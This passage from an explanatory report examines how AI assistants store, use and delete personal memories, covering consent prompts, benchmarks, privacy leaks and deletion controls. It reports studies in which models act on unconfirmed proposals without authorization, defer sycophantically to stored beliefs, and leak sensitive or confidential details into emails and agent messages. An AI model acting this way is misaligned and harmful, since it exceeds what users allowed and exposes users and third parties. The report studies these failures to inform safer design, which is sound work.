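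The researchers built 160 scenarios of this kind and gave an assistant credit only if it acted correctly in both versions of a scenario. They tried four memory systems, including Mem0, with four models. No combination got more than 23% of the pairs right. When the models had the complete history, the best score was 14%.

When two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, kept a proposal that the user had ignored, they wrongly recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user in 86% to 100% of cases, depending on the agent and the model.

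Labeling each proposal as accepted or ignored raised the share of pairs that one model, DeepSeek with reasoning turned on, got right from 7% to 73%. Chen and colleagues then added a record of who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it and where it applies, along with a check against the original dialogue before any consequential action. With one of the memory systems, these changes cut the rate of unauthorized actions from 30% to 9% for DeepSeek and from 44% to 8% for another model, Qwen.

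The conversations in these tests were artificial, and the proposals concerned only what an assistant may do, not what is true of the user. The results still support storing explicit "pending" and "confirmed" labels, because the models rarely worked out the difference themselves. Silence is also common in WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, where users didn't take up 24.3% of the assistant's proposals and accepted another 41.3% only implicitly. Implicitly accepting a vegetarian recipe, for example, shouldn't confirm an entry about the user's diet.

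### When a question is worth its cost

Asking about everything would be exhausting, so an assistant needs some way to decide when to ask. The following rule is an illustration, not an established formula. Let p be the probability that an entry is both right and welcome, B the benefit of saving such an entry, L the loss from saving a wrong or unwelcome one, and a the cost of asking, which covers the interruption and any discomfort. If users always answer correctly, the three options have these expected values:

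```
save without asking:   p × B − (1 − p) × L
ask first:             p × B − a
don't save:            0
```

Asking is better than not saving when p × B is greater than a, which means p > a/B. Asking is better than saving without asking when the expected loss it prevents, (1 − p) × L, is greater than a, which means p < 1 − a/L. So asking is best when p is between a/B and 1 − a/L.

Suppose a useful entry is worth 1 and the burden of answering a question is 0.2. The lower limit for asking is then 0.2, and the upper limit depends on L, the harm from a bad entry. The upper limit is 0.96 when L = 5 and 0.996 when L = 50. An assistant that is 98% sure of an entry should therefore save it without asking if L = 5, but ask first if L = 50.

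For a very harmless entry, the range disappears. If L is 0.1, a wrong save does less harm than the question, so the assistant should never ask. Developers should be slow to assume that L is so small, though, because an entry that looks harmless can still do harm. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) found, in 100 test scenarios, that a stored preference like "Prefers short, simple answers" made every model it tested leave out critical information, mostly without any notice that it was missing. A narrower entry, such as "Prefers short answers to everyday questions", might be safer than either saving the broad one or asking about it.

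An assistant that looked only at accuracy would overestimate p, because an inference must be welcome as well as right. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study rated some inferences as accurate but saw little use in the system knowing them. Excluding those, about two thirds of the rated inferences would be candidates for saving. With p at 0.67, asking is the best option for either value of L.

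The upper limits also require more precision than anyone can expect from a model's confidence scores. To be reasonably sure that at most 4 entries in 1,000 are wrong, a developer would have to check about 750 of them and find no errors. Until someone has done that for a given kind of entry, an assistant shouldn't save a potentially harmful entry of that kind without asking the user just because the model's confidence score is 0.996.

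This calculation leaves out any legal duty to obtain consent. The rule would let an assistant save a diagnosis without asking once p was high enough, but the GDPR's requirement of explicit consent for health information applies however high p is. That requirement makes sense because it leaves the decision to the user, who would bear most of the loss. Otherwise the company, which gains from saving, would estimate B, L and a.

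A company worried about interrupting people can ask for consent in advance, but it can't skip consent just to avoid annoying them with a prompt.

### Prompts for the example message

The person with the fever asked for a vegetarian dinner and a note to their manager. They are unwell and want the note finished, so the assistant should complete both tasks before asking about memory. The prompts below are invented.

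| Possible entry | Poor prompt | The problem | Better prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is vegetarian" | "Got it, you're vegetarian! Saved." | It presents a guess as a fact and doesn't wait for an answer | "Should future dinner suggestions be vegetarian too?" Buttons: "Yes", "Just this time" |
| "Has a chronic illness" | "Do you have a chronic illness?" | It reveals the guess | No question |
| "Has had a fever for three weeks" | "Save your health details for better answers?" | It is vague about the details and advertises a benefit | No question unless the user asks to save it. Then: "Save 'Has had a fever since mid-May' until 30 June, for messages to your manager?" Buttons: "Save", "Don't save" |
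| "Manager took an absence badly last year" | "Remember that your manager is difficult about sick leave?" | It adds a judgment of someone who has no say | No question |
| "Leave health details out of absence notes" | "Save 4 new memories?" Buttons: "Save all", "Later" | It hides four decisions behind one button and offers no way to refuse | If the user deleted the fever from the draft: "Leave health details out of future absence notes?" Buttons: "Yes", "No" |

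It is better for the assistant to ask whether it should suggest vegetarian dinners, so the user doesn't have to explain whether the reason is religion, health or a visiting friend. If the user says yes, the entry should read "Suggest vegetarian dinners", because "Is vegetarian" would still go beyond what the user said.

Each prompt should also let the user open the message that led to it. In Monteiro and colleagues' study, participants used this kind of evidence to tell whether the system had misread the context or made something up, and to decide what to correct. Showing the source of an entry is also useful because text from elsewhere, such as a pasted job advertisement, can cause false entries.

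Wording and button design can push people towards one answer. "Save this to get more helpful answers" mentions only the benefit, and a large "Save" button beside a small gray "Not now" makes saving the easier choice. A "Later" button is worse than a "No" button because it turns a refusal into permission to ask again. Repeating a question until the user gives in also pushes them towards one answer. A prompt that saves the entry when the user closes the prompt would be open to the same legal objection as a pre-ticked box. The studies of MemoSync and Semantic Commit compared whole systems rather than different wordings, so they don't show how much wording changes people's answers to memory prompts.

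### Questions that reveal the guess

Asking a user "Do you have a chronic illness?" is risky however the question is worded. It may alarm a user who is well, and a user who is ill learns from it that the system has inferred the illness, possibly on a screen that a colleague can see. Declining to answer may also look like an admission, and Kaneko and colleagues' simulations suggest that models can treat it as one.

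Even an accurate inference can upset people. One participant in Monteiro and colleagues' study saw an inference about persevering under strain, which the tool had drawn from chats about caregiving and intensive coursework. The participant recognized the struggles, and reading about them brought back memories. They felt uncomfortable because they hadn't expected to see this, and were struck by how much they had shared with OpenAI. The study had prepared people to see inferences about themselves, but a confirmation prompt in the middle of an ordinary task would come without that warning.

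In the illustrative rule, a is high when the question would hurt the user. If a is 2 and B is 1, asking is never better than leaving the entry out. But with L = 50, the rule still calls for saving without asking once p is above about 0.98, so the system would secretly save high-probability guesses that are the hardest to ask about. To prevent this, the rule should also bar an assistant from saving a sensitive inference that it can't reasonably ask about.

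To find out more gently what the user needs, the assistant could ask at the end of the chat, "Is there anything from this conversation you'd like to keep for next time?" This suggests no diagnosis and lets the user choose the words, but it will miss useful entries because many people will say no or ignore it. Another gentle option is a notice such as "This chat mentions health, so nothing from it will be saved unless you ask." It refers only to what the user has said, and would reassure the person with the fever without raising the possibility of a chronic illness.

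### Remembering a refusal

If the software keeps no record of a rejection, it may ask again whether to save "has a chronic illness" the next time the user mentions a fever. But storing "User rejected: has a chronic illness" keeps the information that the user refused to have saved. The user may have rejected the entry because it is false, because it is true but private, or because the question came at a bad moment, so a later model could easily misread a stored "no" as a denial or as a sign that the subject is sensitive.

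To avoid asking again about an entry the user rejected, the system can store a fingerprint of the entry, such as a hash, instead of its text. A hash function turns a sentence into a string of characters that software can't directly turn back into the sentence. When the system proposes an entry, it computes the new hash and compares it with the old ones. But "Has a chronic illness" and "Has a long-term illness" produce completely different hashes, so the system may ask again after a small change of wording. The secrecy is also weak, because anyone who obtains the list can hash a few thousand common diagnoses and look for matches, unless the company mixes in a secret key and protects it.

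Another option is for the software to block a particular message as a source of entries about the user, without recording what it had proposed. If the user later deletes the chat, the software can delete the block too. The block reveals very little, but it doesn't cover a new message about a fever, which could lead to the same guess.

A third option is a broader rule, such as "Don't suggest entries about health". It covers new messages and different wordings, and the user can read and change it, but it also blocks the suggestion to save the nut allergy. Setting such a rule may itself hint at an illness, though much less so if the rule is on for everyone by default.

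It seems a reasonable compromise for the assistant to block the source after a first refusal and offer the broader rule after a second. The user would see at most two unwanted questions on a subject, and the profile would contain no copy of the rejected entry. For an inference as sensitive as a chronic illness, even one question is too many, so the broader rule should apply from the start.

### How people respond to repeated questions

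People who face many permission requests may start approving them without reading, which researchers call consent fatigue. Monteiro and colleagues, citing earlier research on permissions for personal devices, warn that requiring approval for every action by an outside tool could become an unmanageable burden. Some of their participants still wanted to approve every action, and one wanted to check a tool's actions "at least initially". Case-by-case review takes account of context but requires more effort than setting lasting preferences, and the researchers leave open how to balance the two.

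The results of the largest test of confirmation before saving are somewhat encouraging. Zhang, Li and colleagues had 132 participants work with a coding agent on two web applications, one for renting apartments and one for renting cars, for about two hours in total. Some participants used MemoSync, which asks for confirmation before saving, while others used either automatic memory or an instruction file that developers maintain by hand. The MemoSync group performed significantly better on the tasks and checked and corrected much more than the other groups, without reporting a higher workload. In a separate trial, nine developers used MemoSync on their own projects for a week and fitted the reviews into their everyday work.

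The test doesn't isolate the effect of confirmation, because MemoSync also shows which entries the agent plans to use, marks them as the agent works, and checks afterwards whether it followed them. The entries were also easy to judge. A developer knows at once whether "All amounts in this project settle in USD" is right and benefits from it within the hour, whereas someone chatting about dinner benefits less, and later, from answering a confirmation request.

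Vaithilingam and colleagues found a similar pattern in a smaller study, but with clearer drawbacks. Twelve people each added new information to two 30-item lists, a game design document and the memory of an assistant that gives financial advice. They used Semantic Commit for one list and ChatGPT's Canvas, which edits a document on request, for the other. Nine of the 12 said Semantic Commit gave them more control. Reported workload didn't differ significantly between the two tools, which surprised the researchers, but participants took an average of 5 minutes 41 seconds with Semantic Commit and 4 minutes 7 seconds with Canvas. One participant found the confirmation steps "overkill" when there were few conflicts.

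Participants didn't always check as carefully as they said they would. Eight said they wouldn't trust an AI's changes without verifying them. But in nine of the 18 cases where Canvas failed to find any conflicts, participants accepted the result without looking further. Five people using Semantic Commit skipped parts of the list that the tool hadn't flagged, taking the lack of a warning to mean that everything was fine. Checking was the whole task in this study, so people will probably check less at home, where memory is a side issue.

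The severity of fatigue depends mainly on how many questions users are asked. The Reflective Layer produced about two inferences per message, so asking about each one would mean about 40 questions a day for someone who sends 20 messages. ChatGPT saved far fewer memories. In the profiles Dash and colleagues audited, asking only about entries that contained special-category data or went beyond what the user had directly said would have meant about nine questions per person over at least three months, which seems manageable. A confirmation step can therefore work if the system discards most candidate memories before anyone sees them.

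Unread approvals also change when asking is worthwhile. The earlier rule assumed that users catch every wrong entry. If they catch only a share c, the value of asking falls to p × B − (1 − p) × (1 − c) × L − a. With a = 0.2 and B = 1 as before, the range in which asking is best becomes narrower:

| Share of wrong entries caught | Ask when p is between (L = 5) | Ask when p is between (L = 50) |
|---|---|---|
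| All | 0.20 and 0.96 | 0.20 and 0.996 |
| 90% | 0.47 and 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.996 |
| Half | 0.77 and 0.92 | 0.97 and 0.992 |

For a potentially harmful entry with p = 0.9, asking is the best choice if users read the prompt carefully. If they catch only half of the errors, the assistant should leave the entry out without asking. A prompt that people approve by habit gives them little protection, and the company can still cite it as proof that they agreed.

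None of these studies ran long enough to show how the share of errors people catch changes after months of prompts. A developer could estimate this share from how often users later delete or correct entries they had approved. The estimate would be too high, because it would miss wrong entries that nobody notices.

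## What happens when a stored profile is used

An entry in a stored profile has no effect until software adds it to the model's input with a new request. Whether the entry then helps or harms depends on the conversation, which nobody could foresee when the entry was saved.

### How software selects entries

Many assistants give the model the whole list of entries. If the person with the fever asks for a cover letter, the model also receives the entries about the fever, the vegetarian dinner and the manager, and has to work out that none of them belongs in the letter. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* criticizes earlier approaches for leaving that judgment to the model, and proposes organizing the entries first.

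Software can select only the relevant entries by converting each entry and the question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measuring how similar the lists are. Similarity is only a rough guide to which entries should be used. For example, "Manager took an absence badly last year" is close in meaning to a request for a cover letter because both concern work, but a new employer shouldn't read it.

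*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods with 500 cases, each pairing a question with 4 to 16 stored entries. In 200 cases, the profile contained irrelevant entries from another part of the user's life. In another 200, the question needed an objective answer, but the profile contained a belief or trait that might bias it. The remaining 100 questions needed a stored entry for a good answer. The figures below are average failure rates.

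| Entries the model received | Used an irrelevant entry | Deferred to a stored belief or trait | Failed to use an entry it needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 50% | 88% | 20% |
| Only those at least 60% similar to the question | 0% | 14% | 97% |

The strict threshold prevented misuse mostly by withholding the profile. A less drastic method, having a second language model choose the entries, cut the use of irrelevant entries from 50% to 31% but raised the rate of missed entries from 19% to 27%. It barely changed how often models deferred to the user's beliefs.

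The last column of the table also shows that memory can be useful. Models failed a fifth of these questions when they had the whole profile and nearly all of them when most of it was missing. But the researchers chose questions that needed a stored fact, so the result doesn't show how often memory improves an ordinary answer. The 87 ChatGPT users in the study mentioned earlier did not consistently prefer answers that drew on memory.

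### What 12 disabled users noticed

Memory helps some people far more than others. *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, a September 2026 paper from Carnegie Mellon University and Indiana University, is based on interviews with 12 disabled adults in the United States about assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Seven welcomed not having to repeat themselves. An assistant rarely asks about a disability, so without memory the user has to explain their needs again in each new chat. The researchers argue that memory is an accessibility feature for someone who types slowly.

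Participants also described stored facts turning up where they didn't belong. One had told an assistant that caregivers prepared things for them in the morning. After that, whenever it suggested a glass of water before bed, it added that a caregiver should loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver was there. The participant gave up correcting it and now scrolls past the last line of every answer. Another participant, who does research for clients, found that an assistant had attached a client's details to them and listed employers they had never worked for. The first participant, who kept a separate persona for nutrition, also asked in an ordinary chat where to have dinner with a friend, and the assistant objected that the suggestion didn't fit their diet.

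An assistant that remembered a fact didn't always use it when it mattered. Five participants said an assistant had ignored a physical limitation they had told it about. One of them uses a power wheelchair and had described their muscular dystrophy to the assistant. When they were feeling unwell, it suggested taking a walk.

The interviewer proposed a control on each message for choosing whether the assistant should remember it. Eight participants discussed the idea and four declined it. One said they wouldn't notice what the assistant saved anyway, another was happy with things as they were, and a third didn't want the assistant to remember them at all. The fourth said they couldn't predict when a fact would become relevant. The same problem affects any confirmation step that asks about an entry only when saving it. A user can judge whether "Suggest vegetarian dinners" is true without being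 able to foresee every conversation in which it might come up.

Other participants wanted different kinds of control:

- **Scope:** one already kept work and personal life in separate assistants, because untangling an unwanted overlap was harder than explaining something again.
- **Access:** one was happy for ChatGPT to remember everything as long as nobody else could open the account.
- **Retention:** one wanted the assistant to forget a project once it was finished, and to keep nothing for more than a year.
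- **Provenance:** one wanted the assistant to say which earlier remark it was drawing on and why.

The 12 participants, mostly experienced with technology, described what they remembered noticing, so they couldn't report cases where a stored fact changed an answer without their knowing. The interviewer had also suggested several of the designs, so the responses show how people react to an idea more than what they would ask for unprompted.

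### Irrelevant facts and agreeable answers

Researchers have measured two of these problems across many models. In cross-domain leakage, a fact from one part of the user's life distorts an answer about another, as the diet did with the dinner plans. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, and memory can make it worse by supplying beliefs the user hasn't mentioned in the current chat.

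Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models, most of them from 2025, with all entries available. The results for four of them show that a higher rate of one failure doesn't always come with a higher rate of another.

| Model | Cross-domain leakage | Sycophancy | Failed to use a needed entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 88% | 2% |
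| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 100% | 4% |
| Median of all 18 | 53% | 98% | 17% |

Claude Opus 4.5 used nearly every entry it needed and ignored most irrelevant ones, so a model can avoid leakage without ignoring useful memories. Leakage was worst when the memories were about education and formative experiences and the question was about health, with an average failure rate of 61%. In another common failure, the model applied the user's traits to someone else in the question, much as the assistant in the interviews confused a client with the participant.

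These rates are much higher than anyone should expect in everyday use, because the researchers ran an automated search for combinations of entries and questions that made models fail, and counted a case as a failure if any one of three answers went wrong. Memory still seems to be a large part of the cause. Replacing a case's entries with those from another case cut leakage to between a half and a twelfth of its original rate, and switching memory off substantially reduced sycophancy.

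*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy with newer memory software, including Mem0. In one example, a user says their school taught them that the Great Wall is visible from space, and later asks neutrally whether it is. Without memory, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74% of such factual questions correctly. With seven memory systems, it answered between 56% and 63% correctly. The share of answers that followed the misleading memory rose from 19% to between 32% and 43%.

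Better retrieval wouldn't prevent most of these errors. In three systems examined with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, about 61% of errors occurred after the software had found the right information. Telling DeepSeek to use memory only when appropriate helped when a stored preference conflicted with evidence, but made its personalized answers 13 to 21 percentage points less accurate. Asking "Are you sure?" made the problem worse, apparently because it led the model to follow the user's earlier views more closely.

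In the same tests, the benefits depended on the model. On questions that called for personalization, Qwen3-8B was more accurate with every memory system than with the full text of past conversations, while DeepSeek was less accurate with every one. A condensed profile may help a weak model find relevant information but leave out details that a stronger model could have used. Neither comparison shows how the models would have done with no information about the user.

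### Stored facts in messages to other people

Mistakes in using a profile matter more when an assistant writes to someone other than the user, because the user can't take back what the recipient has read. Even a harmless preference may need to stay out of such a message. A user who enjoys jokes in recipes, for example, probably doesn't want one in a letter to a tax office. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models avoid applying stored preferences that don't suit the recipient.

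Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, applied contextual integrity to more sensitive facts. They created ten fictional users, each with about 147 stored facts and 46 writing tasks, such as applying for a loan or explaining symptoms to an emergency room. The same fact could be necessary for one recipient and inappropriate for another. GPT-5 labeled each pairing of fact and recipient from the viewpoints of people who care a great deal, moderately or very little about privacy, and the researchers scored only the pairings on which all three agreed.

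Each model attempted every task five times. The main measure was the share of facts a model revealed at least once in a task where it should have withheld them. This share ranged from 15% for GPT-4o to 69% for Qwen-3 32B, with GPT-5 at 25% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 44%. GPT-5 may have had an advantage because the labels came from its own judgments. On average, none of the eight models included more than 60% of the facts the recipient needed.

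One message to a financial aid office mentioned a change in the user's blood pressure medication, and another to a landlord mentioned a suspended nursing license. More often, models picked the relevant subject but not the right details within it. GPT-5 gave the financial aid office 82% of the financial facts the office needed, but also 14% of those that should have been withheld.

Small risks add up as people keep using an assistant. GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the protected facts after one task and 9.6% after 40, with one attempt at each. If messages are independent, a fact with a 1% chance of appearing in each message has about a one-in-three chance of appearing in at least one of 40 (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). Violations also rose as the researchers added more inappropriate facts to the profile, while the share of necessary facts in the messages stayed the same, which is a practical argument for storing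 less.

Newer models rarely name a sensitive fact when told to be careful, but they still hint at it. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave five models from 2026 a profile containing three entries about one sensitive trait, such as diabetes, pregnancy or a religion. The models replied to routine requests about hotels, travel and meals that didn't require knowing the trait. Another model read only the reply and guessed the user's private traits.

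| Model | Trait guessed, ordinary instructions | Trait guessed, with a privacy instruction | Trait named, with a privacy instruction | Replies that met the user's stated needs, with a privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36% | 21% | 0% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24% | 15% | 1% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17% | 13% | 0% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54% | 24% | 3% | 96% |
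| Muse Spark 1.3 | 60% | 33% | 15% | 95% |

The figures for guessed traits are how often the reader's first guess was right, minus how often it was right when the replies were written without the sensitive entries. A case counts as a leak if any of five replies revealed the trait, so the rate for a single reply would be lower.

Hints included requests for a fridge for temperature-sensitive medication and for a seat with easy access to a restroom. A reply saying that the user keeps kosher also counted as a hint, though it all but names the religion, because the list of words that counted as naming Judaism included "Jewish" but not "kosher". The gap between naming and hinting therefore depends partly on how the researchers defined naming, but the recipient learns the trait either way.

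The privacy instruction barely affected how well the replies met users' needs, but in CIMemories, stricter instructions made GPT-5 leave out necessary facts as well as private ones. The two tests differ too much to prove that models have improved, but the newer results show that an assistant can use a profile to arrange a suitable meal and still reveal less.

Storing a need without its diagnosis gives only limited protection. When Huang and colleagues removed the names of conditions from the entries but kept details such as insulin on a list of medical expenses, GPT-6.1 Sol leaked the trait almost as often (20.6%, down from 21.0%). Stating only the diagnosis led to fewer leaks (14.0%), probably because the model had fewer details to pass on. An entry such as "Suggest recipes without gluten" is still more discreet than a medical record, but the assistant also needs to phrase requests carefully.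 For example, it could ask whether a hotel room has a fridge without mentioning medication.

### Advertising

An advertiser can benefit from a profile without reading it, because the company that runs the assistant can use the profile to choose ads. Axios reports that Meta already uses conversations with Meta AI this way, including some interactions through its smart glasses.

Meta says it excludes seven subjects from ad targeting, including health and religion. Debt, divorce and job loss aren't among them, although any of these could make someone easier to sell to. An exclusion based on subject may also miss what a conversation implies. It would protect the person with the fever when they ask for a sick note, but perhaps not when they ask how to manage on less pay.

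Meta announced this use rather than asking people for permission. Someone who tells Meta AI "I'm a vegan" to get better recipes has agreed to have that remembered, but not to see ads chosen because of it. Meta has begun rolling out an Incognito Chat that it says stores nothing, but users have to think of it before they type. They also have to know which assistant they are talking to, because Meta's promise to keep conversations away from its ad systems covers Muse but not Meta AI.

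OpenAI has introduced ads in ChatGPT based on the content of conversations, as Monteiro and colleagues noted. Showing an ad for running shoes beside a question about running shoes requires no memory, but an ad chosen from a stored profile can draw on something the user said months earlier for another reason. A user who turns on memory to get better answers hasn't agreed to either kind of ad, and under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule the company would have to justify the new use separately.

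Advertising could also affect what information assistants collect, because a company that earns money from private details has a reason to let its assistant request them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Axios that the more information a system has about someone, the easier it becomes to request further private details in a way that feels natural.

### Connected accounts and personal agents

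Assistants can also use information that the user never typed into a chat. Google's Personal Intelligence draws on connected services such as Gmail, and OpenAI has announced an optional feature called Computer History that records which apps and websites a person uses. Choosing one of these sources is a more specific decision than leaving memory on. But a user who lets an assistant read their email has not agreed to let it pass the contents on, and the people who wrote to them have not agreed to either.

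*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to such information, using 12 agents and 936 tasks across 11 applications, including email, documents and calendars. In one task, a recruiter asks an agent running GPT-6 Astra to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate. The agent includes details from a confidential background check it finds among the files. The recruiter had allowed the agent to read those files, but the disclosure harmed the candidate's privacy.

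Agents leaked something in 32.5% of tasks for Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, the lowest rate, and 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software, the highest. The researchers had rewritten the tasks to tempt agents into oversharing, for instance by asking for a briefing that a reader could understand without other documents, so typical requests should cause fewer leaks. The more informative result is the difference between kinds of information. On average, agents leaked credit card details 17% of the time and personal preferences 85% of the time. The test used data in applications, not stored profiles, but profiles mostly contain preferences too.

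Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse combine memory with the power to act through the user's accounts. An agent that knows about a nut allergy can book a suitable restaurant without asking. It can also put a stored fact into an email and send it without showing the user first.

Jarin and colleagues showed that an assistant can reveal details from a stored profile in emails it sends. In June and July 2026, they had Gemini send emails for fictional users, and counted a detail as leaked only if it appeared in the email but not in the current conversation. Gemini leaked the tested detail 31.9% of the time, and 59 of the 83 personal attributes reached a recipient at least once, including a miscarriage, heavy drinking and an immigration status. The rate isn't an estimate for ordinary use, because the researchers wrote some of the prompts to draw the information out, and Gemini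 was the only assistant in their study that would send emails by itself.

By connecting an email account, the user agrees that the agent may write to people, and some messages have to include personal details, such as a nut allergy in a restaurant booking. That agreement doesn't extend to everything the agent remembers, and agreeing to memory doesn't settle who else may learn what is stored. Huang and colleagues suggest that an agent should explain the risk and get the user's approval before sending a reply that could reveal something sensitive. Limiting approval to those replies would spare the user from checking every restaurant booking, but the agent would have to recognize hints as well as named conditions. For example, a request for a medication fridge could suggest that the user has diabetes, but a filter that searched for the word "diabetes" would miss it.

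## Seeing, correcting and deleting a profile

Users can view, correct and delete parts of their profile, but most controls in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini change only one copy of the information. If a user regrets mentioning an illness and deletes one copy, the assistant can still hint at it in an email as long as it can read another.

### What each control changes

ChatGPT has the most controls. This table follows the October 2026 version of OpenAI's help page.

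| Control in ChatGPT | Effect | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the information less often | The chat, file or email it came from |
| Deleting a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using that entry | Mentions in past chats; possibly a log, for up to 30 days |
| Deleting a chat | The conversation disappears | Any saved memory made from it |
| Turning off "Reference chat history" | OpenAI deletes what it remembered from past chats within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |
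| "Delete and turn off memory" | Deletes the information shown in the memory summary and turns memory off | Past chats |
| Turning memory off | ChatGPT stops using memory to personalize answers | Past chats, from which it may create entries again if memory comes back on |
| Disconnecting an app | ChatGPT can no longer read the app | Past chats that used the app's content |

"Don't mention this again" is the easiest of these controls to misunderstand. It makes ChatGPT less likely to raise a subject but doesn't delete the record, so someone who selects it after ChatGPT brings up a miscarriage may wrongly think the record is gone. The summary can also omit details, and OpenAI doesn't explain what happens to those details when a user selects "Delete and turn off memory". The "Sources" list under an answer lets users open or delete some of what shaped it, but the list can be incomplete, so an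 empty one doesn't prove that the profile had no influence.

According to Anthropic, users can edit or delete a topic in Claude's memory, or tell Claude in a chat what to forget, and the change applies from the next conversation. Pausing memory keeps the existing entries but stops Claude from using them, and chats held during the pause stay out of memory even after the user turns it back on. Resetting memory permanently deletes every entry, including those in projects. Neither option deletes old chats, so chat search can still find them unless the user also turns off chat search.

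Google tells Gemini users to delete a past chat if they don't want it to influence later answers (*Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, 2026). They can also edit the Memory summary. When Ellis told Gemini to remove the fact that the user had two cats, it could no longer answer how many cats there were, but it retained the fact that the user had changed something about cats. If the removed fact were about an illness, what remained would reveal most of what the user wanted to remove. Ellis had mentioned the cats in Afrikaans, but they appeared in the summary in English, so users may not find a fact by searching their profile for the words they used.

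Temporary chats avoid many of these problems. In ChatGPT, they never create or update memories, and the user chooses at the start whether the chat may read existing ones. Saving a temporary chat turns it into a regular one, which ChatGPT can then use for memory. Google keeps Gemini's temporary chats for 72 hours. Claude's incognito chats stay out of memory and chat history, but on Team and Enterprise plans, Anthropic retains them for at least 30 days and the organization's owners can export them.

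### Tracing the fever

Suppose the person with the fever had an assistant write the sick note and send it through a connected email account, and now wants every trace of the illness gone. The fact could survive in all of these places:

| Place | What may remain | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat | The message and the sick note | Delete the chat, even if it is archived |
| Later chats | A cover letter that alludes to the illness | Delete those chats too |
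| Saved entry | "Has had a fever for three weeks" | Delete the entry |
| Summary | "Has had recent health problems" | Correct or delete that line |
| Inferred entry | "Has a chronic illness" | Find it and delete it separately |
| Connected app | The note in the "Sent" folder | Delete the email or disconnect the app |
| Company logs and reviewed chats | A copy the user can't see | Wait for it to expire |
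| An agent's own notes | "Keep messages to manager short; user unwell" | Clear the agent's files |

The inferred entry is easy to miss because a search for "fever" won't find it. Few people would think to look where the agent's notes are kept. When Gemini carries out a task, it can save text files and code on a remote computer, and Google warns that these may contain sensitive details. Deleting Gemini activity doesn't delete these files, so users must clear them on a separate settings page for tasks. Deleting an email from Gmail may also take days to affect the information Gemini has.

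OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. If human reviewers have read a Gemini chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it. Google disconnects these chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, but their content can still identify the user.

The order of the steps matters, because software that rereads old chats could recreate an entry that the user has just deleted.

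1. Read the profile, open any chats it links to, and search the chat history for "fever", "sick" and the manager's name.
2. Delete the chats and uploaded files that mention the illness.
3. Delete the email, or disconnect the email account.
4. Delete the saved entry, any inferred entries, and the line in the summary.
5. Clear the agent's files.
6. A month later, ask a specific question, such as "Have I been ill this year?"

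Asking about specific attributes works better than asking "What do you know about me?" Jarin and colleagues recovered far more from ChatGPT by asking about each attribute. In ChatGPT, a good place to ask is a temporary chat that can read existing memories, since the question then adds nothing to the profile. If the answer leaves something out, that information may still be stored, because the model may have failed to retrieve it. None of these steps removes information from the manager's inbox or from a model that the company has already trained on the chat.

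### Why inferences should go with their source

If the user deletes the fever message but "Has a chronic illness" stays, the profile becomes less accurate because it loses a true, temporary fact and keeps a doubtful guess. Nobody can then check the message to see how weak the evidence was. Deleting a source should therefore also remove any conclusions the system drew from it, unless other evidence supports them.

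Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, shows that assistants can still reveal information after a user deletes it. In one example, a user removed a sensitive fact from Copilot's saved memories and Copilot said it would not retain it, but a later reply mentioned the fact because it was still in the chat history. In another, a user deleted the Gemini messages that mentioned Paris, but Gemini could still infer the user's location from its own earlier replies.

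Ohrimenko proposes a strict definition of deletion. When a message m goes, so must every reply that the model wrote with m in its context, every reply written with one of those in its context, and so on:

```
Dep(m) = {m} together with Dep(r),
         for every reply r that had m in its context
```

Suppose message 1 mentions the fever, reply 2 is the sick note, message 3 is "Make it shorter", and reply 4 is the shorter note. Deleting message 1 also removes replies 2 and 4, but not message 3. This requires a provenance graph, a record of which messages were in the model's input for each reply. Chat products usually send the model the whole conversation each time, so under this rule deleting an early message would delete every later reply. Ohrimenko's prototype, DeLLM, avoids this by giving the model only the five most relevant earlier messages.

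Ohrimenko tested DeLLM with 100 invented people, each described by ten facts. After a request to delete one fact, an ordinary assistant with memory still answered questions about it correctly at least 96% of the time. DeLLM answered them correctly 2.5% of the time, close to the 1% to 1.7% for a model with no memory, and it could still answer questions about the other facts. In a smaller test, matching DeLLM's deletion rate by deleting all messages similar to the unwanted fact cut accuracy on the facts the user wanted to keep from 100% to about 26%.

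Reading fewer messages makes the answers less accurate. On a separate set of conversations, DeLLM answered 79% and 69% of questions correctly with two models, compared with 84% and 76% when the same models had the full history. The tests used small models from 2025, and the requests identified exactly which message to delete. The graph also doesn't connect a user's own messages to one another, so if the person later writes "Still feverish, so I can't come on Monday either", the system has to find that message by searching.

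For summaries, Ohrimenko suggests recording which messages each one came from and rewriting it from those that remain. The same method would suit inferred entries. If "Has a chronic illness" rested on the fever and an older question about long-term medication, the system would have to judge it again from the question alone. The whole procedure might look like this:

```
to delete a source:
    affected = everything made from the source,
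               everything made from those items, and so on
    delete the source
    for each affected item, oldest first:
        if none of its sources remain: delete it
        else: rewrite it from the remaining sources,
              or delete it if they no longer support it
    tell the user what was deleted or rewritten,
        and when any remaining copies expire
```

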